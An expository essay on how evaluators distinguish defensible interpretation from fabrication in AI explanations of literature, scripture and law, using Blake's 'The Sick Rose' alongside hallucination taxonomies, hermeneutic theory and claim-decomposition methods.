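# Telling Legitimate Interpretation from Fabrication in AI Readings of Literature, Scripture and Law

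## The problem and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will explain a poem, a verse of scripture or a clause of a statute on request. Like human commentary, their explanations must go beyond the words on the page to be useful. Some of what they add is interpretation that a scholar could defend, but some has no basis, such as a line the poet never wrote or a ruling no court ever gave. Evaluators have to tell the two apart even though both are written in the same fluent prose.

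Current models make many errors for that evaluator to catch. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars to seventeen models, and human experts marked the answers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 72.3% of the available marks. On the literary questions, the average across all models was 35.1%, lowered slightly by two models without the usual post-training. A second marker, the model GPT-5.6 Sol, scored a parallel set of answers on separate criteria and gave the literary ones 83.7% for relevance but 36.9% for accuracy.

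### Six claims about one poem

William Blake published "The Sick Rose" in 1794, in his *Songs of Experience*. It has eight lines. In the text of Blake's *The Sick Rose* that the University of Toronto publishes, the speaker begins "O Rose, thou art sick!" An invisible worm, flying at night through a storm, has found the rose's "bed / Of crimson joy", and the worm's "dark secret love" is destroying her life. Suppose that someone asks a model to explain the poem, and that the answer contains these claims:

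- The seventh line reads "And his dark secret lust".
- In a third stanza, a gardener cuts the rose down.
- A worm is destroying the rose.
- The worm stands for secrecy, which spoils love.
- The poem is about venereal disease.
- Blake confirmed in a letter to a friend that he had venereal disease in mind.

Anyone with the poem can check the misquotation, the extra stanza and the paraphrase. The word is "love", the poem has only two stanzas, and a worm is indeed destroying the rose. The paraphrase still needs some care, because Tearle (2016) points out that Blake wrote "Does thy life destroy", not "Did", so a summary in which the rose is already dead would be slightly wrong. Checking the letter requires sources beyond the poem, but whether Blake wrote it is still a question of fact. This letter was invented for the example.

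"True" and "false" are no longer much help with the two readings, because Blake's words are compatible with both but state neither. The secrecy reading is supported by the words "secret" and "love" in the seventh line and the destruction in the eighth. The study guide Crossref-it.info connects these through repression, which it says links love to secrecy and to destructive forces. The venereal disease reading is supported by the sickness, the bed, the "crimson joy" and the love that kills.

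Tearle also sees a case for the worm as death, since worms feed on the dead. 瀬名波 (1997), in *Autoeroticism and Blake*, reviews many rival readings, including Nathan Cervo's, in which the worm is Satan, and then argues that the poem condemns solitary pleasure. Much of the evidence comes from the illustrated plate on which Blake printed the poem. 瀬名波 also argues against competing readings, asking why the speaker would blame the rose for being sick if the worm is a rapist. So readings can gain and lose support without becoming true in the way the paraphrase is true. The critic Leopold Damrosch, whom 瀬名波 quotes, counts at least four ways to read the poem and thinks it is richer for a reader who uses them all, whereas nobody would think it richer for having four rival counts of its stanzas.

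Some readings are wrong, though. One LALA question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. In the model answer, the expert rejects the premise because Othello speaks these lines before he has any suspicions, and "wretch" was then a term of tenderness. An AI that accepts the premise and finds jealousy in the speech has produced a reading that the play contradicts.

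### Interpretation, fabrication and what counts as correct

An *interpretation* is a claim about a text's meaning that goes beyond what the text states but can be argued for from the text and its context. A *fabrication* is content that is presented as coming from the text, its author or its scholarship but has no basis there. The secrecy and venereal readings are interpretations, whatever their merits, while the altered line, the third stanza and the letter are fabrications. Showing that the letter is fake does not refute the reading it was used to defend, which keeps whatever support "sick" and "crimson joy" gave it. A single sentence of output can easily contain both an interpretation and a fabrication, which is a reason to judge claims one at a time.

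*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a source supports a statement about it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. A summary that adds a correct date not given in its source is factual but not faithful.

The strictest kind of support is *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The poem entails that something is harming the rose, but not that the worm stands for secrecy, however well a critic argues for that reading. Requiring entailment would therefore allow only paraphrase.

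*Ground truth* is the answer that a scorer treats as correct, and somebody has to choose it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a model that reads in a passage that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is wrong according to the passage but right about the real world. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state which reference they are using. They also allow a claim to be true, false or unknown, and would treat a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown rather than as a hallucination.

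That verdict is fairer to the secrecy reading than "false", but it is still too coarse. It puts a reading with evidence behind it in the same category as their own example of an unknown, the population of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) instead allows an open-ended question to have a set of valid answers. This works if someone can list the set, but critics are still adding to the set of valid readings of Blake's worm.

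### Two classes of hallucination

Researchers who study invented content mostly call it *hallucination*, but they disagree on what the word covers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", but they propose keeping "hallucination" for confident incorrectness. To identify the type of error a model has made, they reword the question several ways and check whether the correct answer appears among the replies. This procedure requires a question with a known answer, so it could catch the altered line but can't be used to judge an interpretation of the worm.

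Researchers usually divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. An *extrinsic* hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and Ji and colleagues note that it "is not always erroneous". The division is still standard. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, explain it with the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a completion date for the manuscript that is not in the reference answer.

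The scheme correctly classes the altered line in Blake's poem as a contradiction. But the secrecy reading, the venereal reading and the letter all count as extrinsic, because the poem contains none of them. The third stanza probably does too, unless the evaluator treats the poem's length as a fact about the source. This puts two interpretations and two fabrications in the same class, under the label "hallucination".

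An experiment on news summaries found the same mixture. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four systems and one from the BBC's own journalist. Three annotators marked every part of a summary that the article did not support. All three agreed on at least one extrinsic word (one that added information not in the article) in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries, compared with 63.3% to 71.5% for the systems. When annotators checked the flagged system summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google, over 90% of the hallucinations from even the best system proved wrong. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists had added true background knowledge but did not check, so the contrast with the systems is a little less clear.

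That study separated good additions from bad by searching for the facts. A search can settle whether an election took place in 2016 or show that no archive holds Blake's letter, but it will not show what the worm stands for.

### Van Deemter's criticism

Kees van Deemter, a computational linguist at Utrecht, thinks the problem with defining hallucination goes beyond where to draw the boundary. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) starts with a task simple enough that definitions should work, in which a program receives the data that a restaurant is Italian and cheap and must express them in a sentence. Two existing schemes disagree about the results, and each groups together errors that carry different risks. Under the intrinsic/extrinsic scheme, "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "a veggie restaurant" are both extrinsic, although the first keeps all the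 data and the second loses them. A rival scheme, based only on whether input and output follow from each other, cannot distinguish "a veggie restaurant" from "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although only the second contradicts the data.

Van Deemter's repair is to ask both questions, whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output, and then to check for contradiction. Writing I for the input, O for the output and ⊨ for "entails", the main cases are these:

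| Logical relation | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I ⊨ O and O ⊨ I | well matched | "an affordable Italian restaurant" |
| I ⊨ O only | output too weak | "an Italian restaurant" |
| O ⊨ I only | output too strong | "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
| neither, and no contradiction | independent | "a veggie restaurant" |
| neither, and I ⊨ not-O | contradictory | "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

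This is a real improvement for restaurant descriptions but changes little for the poem. The paraphrase is classed as too weak because it omits the storm and the night, which is not a fault in a paraphrase. Both readings and the letter are logically independent of the text. Van Deemter concedes that the logical categories do not depend on what a sentence is about, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same category as "a veggie restaurant". By the same reasoning, the secrecy reading of Blake belongs in that category too.

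Figurative language causes a further difficulty. If a weather report promises "wall-to-wall sunshine", a checker who reads it literally will call the phrase unsupported because there are no walls in the data. Van Deemter answers that a test of whether one statement follows from another must account for metaphor, irony and implication. That seems right for a forecast, where everyone agrees what the phrase means, but readers of Blake are arguing about what the figure means, so the test has no agreed meaning to use.

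Some tasks have no clear input. Someone who asks a model for an essay supplies a prompt, but the essay does not restate it, so van Deemter finds it hard to say what the essay should be faithful to. An essay on "The Sick Rose" falls in between, because it has a source but nobody wants it merely to repeat that source. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, has since objected to the same yes-or-no treatment for a practical reason, which is that errors differ in severity. Falsely stating in a medical summary that the patient was vomiting could harm the patient, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

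### Does invention have a value of its own?

Some researchers object to treating invention as a fault. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that open-ended creative writing may even require additions to the source. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) go further in *Confabulation*. They prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" and define it as a tendency to fill gaps in the available information with a coherent story. They argue that people do this too, and that it helps them make sense of things and communicate.

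Their evidence comes from three dialogue datasets whose replies are labelled as hallucinated or truthful. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to recognise storytelling and used its output, between 0 and 1, as a measure of "narrativity". Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. The gap is about half a standard deviation in the first two and roughly a tenth in HaluEval. Replies with higher narrativity also scored as more coherent, although narrativity accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004).

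The result is interesting but proves little. The gap is widest in the FaithDial replies, which people wrote, so it is hardly evidence of something peculiar to language models. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether human readers benefit. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) likewise proposes picking out the useful inventions and using them.

Even if the benefit is real, it belongs to the story as a story. A student who asks for an imaginary letter from Blake about his rose may get something lively and even illuminating, and nobody has been misled. But if the same letter appears in an answer to the question "What did Blake mean?", the reader takes it as evidence. It would be unusually strong evidence and could sway a dispute in which critics otherwise have only the poem, the plate and Blake's other writings to go on. Van Deemter observes that readers are more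 likely to take a falsehood seriously if it is well written, so narrative skill makes the problem worse. The definition of fabrication includes the word "presented" because the fault lies in offering invention as a report on the text.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An evaluator can err by punishing sound interpretation. Someone who counts every claim not stated in the source as a hallucination will fail the secrecy reading along with the letter, and would have failed nearly three-quarters of the BBC's journalists. An answer key can have the same effect less visibly. LALA's assessors judged literary answers by whether they covered the points the question's author considered necessary, even where several interpretations were reasonable, so a good reading the author had not thought of could lose marks.

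The opposite error is to accept invention as interpretation, and Foster and colleagues found a model doing this. In one of their questions, Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's telephone number from memory. Jane asks where he got "this number", Rob says he picked it up in a vintage shop, and they laugh. The joke depends on "number" as a colloquial word for an eye-catching piece of clothing. The model GPT-OSS 120B explained instead that Rob had bought a vinyl record and had given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. There is no record or song in the story. Qwen3 14B, a smaller model acting as judge, awarded full marks because the answer had explained a double meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same rubric and expert answer, awarded zero.

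An evaluator can easily eliminate either error by making more of the other. If they reject whatever the text does not entail, they will never accept an invention, but they will also reject critics' readings of Blake. An evaluator who accepts whatever the text does not contradict will accept the secrecy reading, and probably the letter too. A single accuracy figure may not show which error is being made, so the two need separate counts. To count them, the evaluator must first decide which readings are sound, and literary critics, theologians and judges decide that differently.

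## Theories of what makes an interpretation acceptable

Critics disagree about what guarantees a correct reading. The literary theorist Steven Mailloux writes that formalists answer "focus on the text", intentionalists answer "discover the author's meaning", and reader-response critics answer "describe the ideal reader's experience". Anyone scoring a model's account of "The Sick Rose" has to choose among such answers first, because the same claim can pass under one and fail under another. Suppose the model had added that the invisible worm is a computer worm, which spreads unseen and ruins whatever it enters. Blake died in 1827 and cannot have meant that, but whether this counts against the reading depends on the theory.

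### The author's meaning

The best-known defence of the view that a text means what its author meant is *Objective Interpretation*, by the American critic E. D. Hirsch (1960). Hirsch argued that readers must work out this meaning before they can judge the text's value or its relevance to themselves. He later called this a distinction between *meaning* and *significance*, where significance is the relation between a text's meaning and something outside it, such as a later period or a reader's own life. His example, quoted in Mantzavinos's encyclopaedia survey *Hermeneutics* (2016), is Matthew Arnold, who publicly attacked his own poem *Empedocles on Etna*. If the poem's meaning had changed along with Arnold's opinion of it, Arnold would have had nothing to repudiate.

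Hirsch's distinction between meaning and significance leaves critics free to say a great deal, provided they make clear which of the two they are discussing. An essay in Public Discourse describes a hypothetical critic who presents Regan and Goneril as the misunderstood heroines of *King Lear*. By Hirsch's standard, this is nonsense as an account of what the play means, but unobjectionable if the critic admits to inverting the play. Likewise, a critic who says that the poem fits a computer worm uncannily well is remarking on its significance, but to say that the worm is a computer worm is to make a false claim about meaning.

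Hirsch offered four criteria for choosing between readings that an author might have meant. A reading must be possible in the language of the time, account for each part of the text, suit the genre, and be coherent. He called the genre criterion "highly presumptive", since an interpreter can easily mistake the genre. Coherence can also fail to settle the choice. In Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", Cleanth Brooks found horror at a dead girl's stillness and F. W. Bateson found consolation in her union with nature, and both readings are coherent. In a passage quoted on a course page at Seton Hill University, Hirsch resolves such cases by asking which context is most probable given "the author's typical outlook". He preferred Bateson's reading because Wordsworth's outlook at the time was close to pantheism.

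In their 1946 essay "The Intentional Fallacy," W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley held that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. Hirsch, in *The Aims of Interpretation*, defends the possibility of knowing what an author meant. He notes that even a theorist who denied that interpretation could be correct once complained that Hirsch had misinterpreted him. Hirsch argues that calling the author's meaning unknowable confuses knowledge with certainty, since a reader may have recovered the meaning without being certain of it.

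In practice, the reply means that an evaluator can rank readings by probability but cannot certify any of them as correct. That seems adequate for Blake, who left other poems, letters and notebooks, but it helps much less with an anonymous ballad or a text that many people wrote over centuries.

The philosopher G. B. Madison makes a deeper complaint in his chapter *A Critique of Hirsch's Validity*. He thinks Hirsch wanted interpretation to be a science, saw that a science needs a fixed object, and so declared the author's meaning to be fixed. Hirsch has an answer to part of this. People recognise an inkwell they saw yesterday even when everything around it has changed, so distinguishing an object from its changing context is an ordinary ability. But even Hirsch, a firm defender of the author's meaning as the single standard, concedes that nothing in the nature of a text forces interpreters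 to adopt that standard. He considers the choice an ethical one and thinks readers ought to seek the author's meaning.

### The reader's horizon

In *Truth and Method*, first published in German in 1960, Hans-Georg Gadamer (1975) focuses more on what happens when readers understand something than on what they should aim at. Readers always bring expectations, which he calls fore-meanings or prejudices, from a background he calls their *horizon*. By prejudice he means a judgment made before all the evidence is in, which may well be right. Once the opening lines make some sense, the reader projects a meaning for the whole text, then keeps or revises it as later lines confirm or contradict it. This movement between part and whole is the *hermeneutic circle*.

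Gadamer thinks readers generally discover that their expectations were wrong by "being pulled up short by the text". For example, someone who takes Blake's "The Sick Rose" for a poem about garden pests can read the first stanza without trouble, but the second gives the worm a "dark secret love", which doesn't fit a pest. Gadamer also expects readers to take the sense of words from the usage of the time or the author, which rules out reading the worm as a computer worm. But he doesn't ask readers to give up their own perspectives, or "horizons", so different readers can find different things in the same poem, as long as their readings hold up when worked out in detail.

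Hirsch pressed Gadamer on how to decide, when two readers disagree about a text at the same moment, which of them is more nearly right. In another chapter of *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* (1988), Madison admits that Gadamer has very little to say about this. He answers on Gadamer's behalf with ten criteria, several of them backed by quotations from Gadamer. A reading should be coherent, take in the whole of the author's relevant work, deal with the questions it raises, stick to questions the text itself raises, and respect the historical context. It should agree with what the author actually wrote and, normally, with established interpretations. It should also uncover a central problem in the work, prompt new questions, and hold up when extended.

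Madison's criteria are quite good headings for a scoring sheet, but they don't produce a score, and Madison doesn't think they could. For instance, agreement with established readings can conflict with the criterion that rewards new questions, and Madison gives no weights. He intends the criteria to guide a decision without determining it, as ethical principles do. Hirsch would presumably say that his question is still unanswered. He may be right, but his own appeal to an author's "typical outlook" also leaves a lot to judgment.

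### The text as a limit

In *Interpretation and Overinterpretation* (1992), Umberto Eco looked for a limit on interpretation that depended on neither the author's mind nor the reader's. He called it the intention of the text, meaning a reader's conjecture about how the text works as a whole, which the reader checks against the text. Following Augustine, he held that a reading of one passage should be accepted if other passages confirm it and rejected if they contradict it. He gave readers a lot of freedom, as did Wolfgang Iser and David Lewis in their work on what stories leave open, but he thought some readings were plainly bad.

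Umberto Eco uses *overinterpretation* to mean building a reading on resemblances that mean nothing. One of his examples is Gabriele Rossetti, a nineteenth-century critic who tried to show that Dante wrote in the secret symbols of the Rosicrucians. The first evidence of that movement dates from three centuries after Dante. Its emblem combines a rose, a cross and a pelican. Dante mentions all three, but Eco objects that they do not appear together as the emblem requires. Eco accepts a detail as a clue only if nothing simpler explains it, it points to one or a few causes, and it fits the other evidence.

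The venereal disease reading of Blake's poem is a fair test of Eco's conditions. A flower bed explains "bed" more simply, and roses are often crimson. But gardening does not explain "joy" or "love", so a sexual reading survives. The step from sex to disease rests on "sick" and "destroy", which have several possible causes, including jealousy, guilt and secrecy. The conditions therefore favour a weaker claim than the model's.

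Richard Rorty, replying to Eco in the same volume, denied that a text has any coherence of its own for a reader to check against. He held that a text has only the coherence its latest reading gave it, and that interpreting a text is just one way of using it. Eco answered that objects do constrain their users. A screwdriver, for example, can open a parcel but shouldn't be put in an ear. His answer shows that some uses are wrong, but not that everyone will agree on which ones. Critics who have exactly the same text of a poem can still read the same word in opposite ways.

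### The community's rules

In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?* (1980), Stanley Fish compares two readings of Blake's "The Tyger". In 1954 Kathleen Raine argued that the tiger is evil, partly because the second line contains "forests", a word she said Blake always used for the fallen natural world. Ten years later Hirsch argued that the poem celebrates the tiger, and he also cited "forests", because it suggests tall, straight, orderly forms. Fish concludes that the word could not settle the dispute, since each critic had already decided what sort of poem it was in. He notes that both critics wrote that there could be no doubt. He thinks such phrases appear where a critic's assumptions are producing the facts. They are worth a second look in a model's output for the same reason.

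If the text doesn't set the limits, the *interpretive community* does, meaning the group of readers who share ways of producing a reading. One of Fish's students told him that she could win approval in any classroom by finding a tension between nature and culture, or by arguing that the text was really about its own composition. She could not, however, argue that the text was a prophecy inspired by the ghost of her Aunt Tilly. The limits also change over time. Critics once dismissed books for discussing the reader's responses, but by 1980 such discussion had its own workshops, newsletter and rival factions.

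Many readers have concluded that on this view nobody can ever be wrong. Maria Reicher, who defends objective interpretation, classes Fish among the "meaning subjectivists", for whom a text has no meaning independent of an interpreting subject. Fish replies that communities rule out readings all the time, and rightly. He agrees with another critic that no critic would consider an "Eskimo" reading of William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily", but he says this is because critics have no accepted method for producing that reading. He argues that scholars would soon develop such a method if someone discovered a letter in which Faulkner confided that he believed he was an Eskimo changeling.

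The reply still allows for a limited kind of error, in which a reader breaks the rules of a community. Reading Blake's worm as a computer worm breaks the rules of every academic community that now reads him. But Fish can't say that a whole community has misread a poem, and neither can an evaluator who adopts his standard. The evaluator must also name the community and the date, since a reading that fails in one department or decade may pass in another.

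Fish's example does not justify fabrication. In his story, scholars *discover* a letter. If a chatbot had made it up, they would have reorganised the study of Faulkner around a letter that didn't exist, and they would want to know. His case against textual facts also depends on a simple textual fact that nobody in the dispute questions, which is that "forests" is in the second line of "The Tyger".

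### A reading as a hypothesis

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1979 that interpreters already use the method by which scientists test theories. They propose a hypothesis, work out what should be true if it is correct, and look. Mantzavinos divides this *hypothetico-deductive method* into five steps:

1. State one or more hypotheses about what the text means.
2. Derive consequences from them, with the help of other assumptions, that are easier to observe.
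3. Gather evidence, such as rhyme, word frequencies, the author's other works or the author's own comments.
4. Compare the rival hypotheses against the evidence.
5. Evaluate them by a stated value, which may be truth but could also be beauty.

If the worm stands for secrecy, the harm it does should be connected with hiding. The poem fits this expectation, since the worm is invisible, comes at night and has a "secret" love. Reading the worm as death accounts for the destruction equally well, but a defender of that reading also has to explain why the destroyer is a kind of love. They can answer that poets often make death a lover. That would save the reading, but only by adding an assumption that needs its own support.

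"Deduction" is too strong a word for this. Secrecy doesn't logically require Blake to write "invisible", and expecting the word depends on assumptions about how poets choose words. "The Tyger" shows how much such assumptions can affect what counts as a success, since Raine and Hirsch each counted "forests" as one. Mantzavinos reports an answer from the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller, who pointed out that astronomers must also separate their facts from their background knowledge. In both fields, people must agree through discussion on what will count as fact for the hypothesis at hand. This answer is reasonable, although it reintroduces something like Fish's community.

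A second difficulty matters more for AI output. Write *H* for a hypothesis, *B* for the background assumptions and *E* for the evidence. If *H* and *B* together predict *E*, then so do *H*, *B* and any further claim *X* that is compatible with them:

If *H* ∧ *B* ⊨ *E*, then (*H* ∧ *X*) ∧ *B* ⊨ *E*.

Evidence that supports *H* also appears to support "*H* and *X*", however irrelevant *X* may be. For example, *H* could be the reading of Blake's "The Sick Rose" as a poem about venereal disease, and *X* the invented claim that Blake confirmed this reading in a letter. The sickness, the bed and the destructive love seem to support both claims together, so the letter seems more credible because of words that have nothing to do with it. Oliver Scholz proposed accepting only the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Mantzavinos objects that nobody agrees on what the best explanation is, and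 relies instead on critical discussion among interpreters. Judging claims one at a time avoids the problem, because the evaluator has to ask what supports *X* alone.

### Which tests survive a change of theory

The theories disagree less about particular outputs than their authors' disputes suggest. The table applies each theory to three general tests and two cases from "The Sick Rose".

| Test or case | Hirsch | Gadamer | Eco | Fish | Føllesdal |
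|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted words are in the text | required | required | required | required by current academic communities | required |
| Reading fits the whole text | one of several criteria | central criterion | central criterion | required by most current communities | source of predictions |
| Reading survives contrary passages | they lower its probability | reader must revise | contradiction defeats it | critics may reinterpret them | they count as failed predictions |
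| A genuine letter from Blake explains the poem | strong evidence | useful but not final | not decisive | depends on the community | evidence, if the aim is Blake's meaning |
| The worm is a computer worm | significance only | fails on period usage | a use of the poem | rejected now, but that could change | fails, if the aim is Blake's meaning |

Quotation accuracy is the safest of the tests. A critic who believes readers create meaning still has to create it from the words on the page, and "dark secret lust" is not there. Checking that cited letters and scholars exist is safe for the same reason. Eco would not have let a genuine letter settle the poem's meaning, but the claim that an invented letter exists is false on his view too.

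The tests of fit with the whole text and survival of counterevidence are nearly as widely shared, but Fish exposes a weakness in them. He sketches a reading of *Pride and Prejudice* in which Jane Austen admires the pompous Mr Collins. The narrator condemns Mr Collins outright, but a critic can keep the reading by declaring the narrator unreliable. An ingenious critic can always explain away counterevidence like this, and a language model can produce such an explanation in seconds. The evaluator should therefore check whether anything else in the novel suggests that the narrator is unreliable. If the only reason to assume so is that the reading requires it, the counterevidence stands.

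The choice of theory begins to affect how a reading is scored when the reading appeals to the author. Anachronism is more complicated because it can mean either giving an old word its modern sense or applying a later idea to an old text. A Mind for Madness' *Authorial Intent and Validity in Interpretation* (2014), a set of notes on Hirsch, discusses a poem of 1744 that mentions a "plastic arm". "Plastic" then meant "able to shape", so a model that explains the phrase as an artificial limb has misread the word. Hirsch, Gadamer and Eco would all reject that reading. A Freudian reading applies a later idea but need not mistake the sense of any word. Fish reports that critics already had a Freudian reading of "A Rose for Emily", and Gadamer leaves room for such readings. Hirsch would ask whether the idea belongs to the author's meaning or only to the text's significance.

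An evaluator therefore needs to state the *interpretive frame* behind a score, meaning the tradition, school, discipline or legal method whose rules the evaluator applies. The frame determines the *interpretive latitude*, which is the range of readings those rules allow for a given text. Frames can come from literary theory, from religious traditions' rules of exegesis, or from accounts of what judges should do, such as Ronald Dworkin's. Mantzavinos suggests adopting an aim provisionally and testing readings against it, without first proving that it is the only proper aim. An evaluator can state the aim in one line at the top of a report.

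### Turning hermeneutics into evaluation criteria

In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tried to bring these ideas into the testing of AI systems. They name three facts about interpretation that evaluations tend to ignore. *Situatedness* means that every reading comes from a particular context. *Plurality* means that several valid readings can coexist. *Ambiguity* means that readings naturally conflict, and that removing the conflict can remove much of what makes a poem worth reading. They conclude that benchmarks should run over several exchanges instead of one prompt, include people as well as machines, and measure cultural context along with the output.

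This is a perspective paper and reports no experiment. Kommers and colleagues point to existing benchmarks that follow parts of their advice, including one that scores chatbots over whole conversations and one built on more than 10,000 human annotations about cultural expectations, but nobody designed those benchmarks to test the three-part scheme. The paper also offers little help against fabrication. It compares marking outputs right or wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. That comparison fits the secrecy reading but not the invented letter, which should be marked right or wrong.

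Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, goes into far more working detail. The main worry there is that users take a model's reading as the settled meaning when the model has stated no frame, offered no alternatives and given no way to find the supporting passages. Razeghi proposes six criteria of "hermeneutic quality":

- *Part–whole integrity*: each claim is faithful to its passage, and the reading as a whole keeps the text's structure, including its exceptions and conflicts.
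- *Ambiguity sensitivity*: the system points to the exact word or inference that is open and gives at least two compatible readings of it.
- *Plurality*: where the evidence allows several readings, the system offers alternatives that differ in their conclusion, evidence or frame and not just in wording.
- *Evidence discipline and traceability*: every claim carries a precise citation or an explicit label such as "uncertain" or "extrapolation".
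- *Procedural reflexivity*: the system criticises its draft, and the revision measurably reduces the errors.
- *User appropriation*: people can contest and edit the output, and a record shows what they changed.

Razeghi also wants the frame written down as a versioned document that users can inspect and challenge. The document for an AI legal assistant might limit the assistant to United States federal appellate cases after a certain date and specify a mainly textualist method for reading statutes.

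Among the claims about "The Sick Rose", the fourth criterion rules out the one about the letter, because there is no passage to cite. It helps less with the readings. The poem entails neither the secrecy reading nor the computer worm reading, so Razeghi's rule labels both "extrapolation". Part–whole integrity could separate them if someone judged how well each fits the poem, as Gadamer and Eco already asked readers to do. The last two criteria concern the process and the user, and a weak reading could do well on both.

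Razeghi describes the paper as conceptual and reports no new benchmark. But the paper links its criteria to existing measures, some of which researchers have tested separately. For ambiguity and plurality it suggests AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one acceptable answer. Those are factual questions whose answers someone can list in advance, which nobody can do for the meanings of Blake's worm. It is not yet known whether two evaluators would give the same poem the same six scores.

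The third proposal comes from *Beyond Hallucination* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML about chatbots that answer questions about public institutions. *Beyond Hallucination* defines *interpretive fidelity* as preserving what an institution means, which sources outrank others, what conditions apply and how much is uncertain, consistently across languages. The framework has four dimensions: factual accuracy, source fidelity, contextual and institutional meaning, and cross-linguistic consistency. Its one worked case is whether a newcomer to Brussels from outside the European Union must take an integration course. A model can answer without inventing any law and still give people who ask in English, French and Dutch different ideas of what they have to do.

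The paper calls the framework preliminary, and a single case can illustrate it but not validate it. Cross-linguistic consistency would be easy to try on literature by asking about the same poem in three languages and comparing the answers. But differences would be harder to score, because French and English critics may have good reasons to read Blake differently, whereas the Brussels answers all have to match one set of rules.

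## Sorting claims by what the text settles

Evaluators judge single claims, but a model's explanation comes in paragraphs, so they have to split it into claims and then label each one by how far the source text settles it. Researchers who check long factual answers call this approach "decompose-then-verify". Their advice on splitting works well for literary commentary, but their set of labels needs an addition.

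### Splitting the output

Suppose a model writes, "The worm may stand for secrecy, which spoils love, as Blake confirmed in a letter to a friend." The reading and the invented letter need to be judged separately.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that uses a language model to split text into claims. The model removes unverifiable content, drops sentences that remain ambiguous in context, and breaks the rest into claims that make sense on their own. It adds context in square brackets, so "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". In a test on answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original sentence and its context.

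Claimify's brackets are worth copying, but its first stage is unsuitable for evaluating literary commentary. One example sentence said that Islamic calligraphy developed many styles, "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization". Claimify kept the claim about styles and discarded the quoted phrase as interpretive. That makes sense for fact-checking, but in an essay on "The Sick Rose" it would discard the readings and keep only the statements about what the poem literally says.

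Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but that one could also extract "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ran from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. The method also affects scores. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) checked one set of AI-written biographies in several ways and found average accuracy from 33.0% to 61.5%. A percentage of supported claims therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how they split and checked the text. For commentary, a sensible rule is to split a sentence wherever two parts could receive different labels, and no further.

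Splitting a sentence can also make an acceptable claim unacceptable by removing its context. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker who finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI would wrongly mark the claim false. Similarly, "secrecy spoils love" is part of what the poem supposedly conveys in the sentence about Blake, but on its own it is a generalisation about human relationships, and any happy secret affair would count against it. The missing context can be restored in brackets, as in "[The poem suggests that] secrecy spoils love."

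Hedges are even easier to lose, and an evaluator who drops one will judge a claim that the model did not make. Shortening "The worm may stand for secrecy" to "The worm stands for secrecy" turns a claim that the reading is available into a claim that it is right. Dropping an attribution causes the same problem. If "Nathan Cervo reads the worm as Satan" becomes "The worm is Satan," a fact about a critic that readers can confirm in a library becomes a reading of the poem.

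Splitting sentences into claims can also separate a reading from its reasons. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) automatically splits sentences at adverbial clauses, including those beginning with "because". This suits news, but it would divide "The worm stands for secrecy because Blake calls its love 'secret'" into a correct quotation and a reading with no support. The evaluator should check the quotation separately but keep a copy with the reading.

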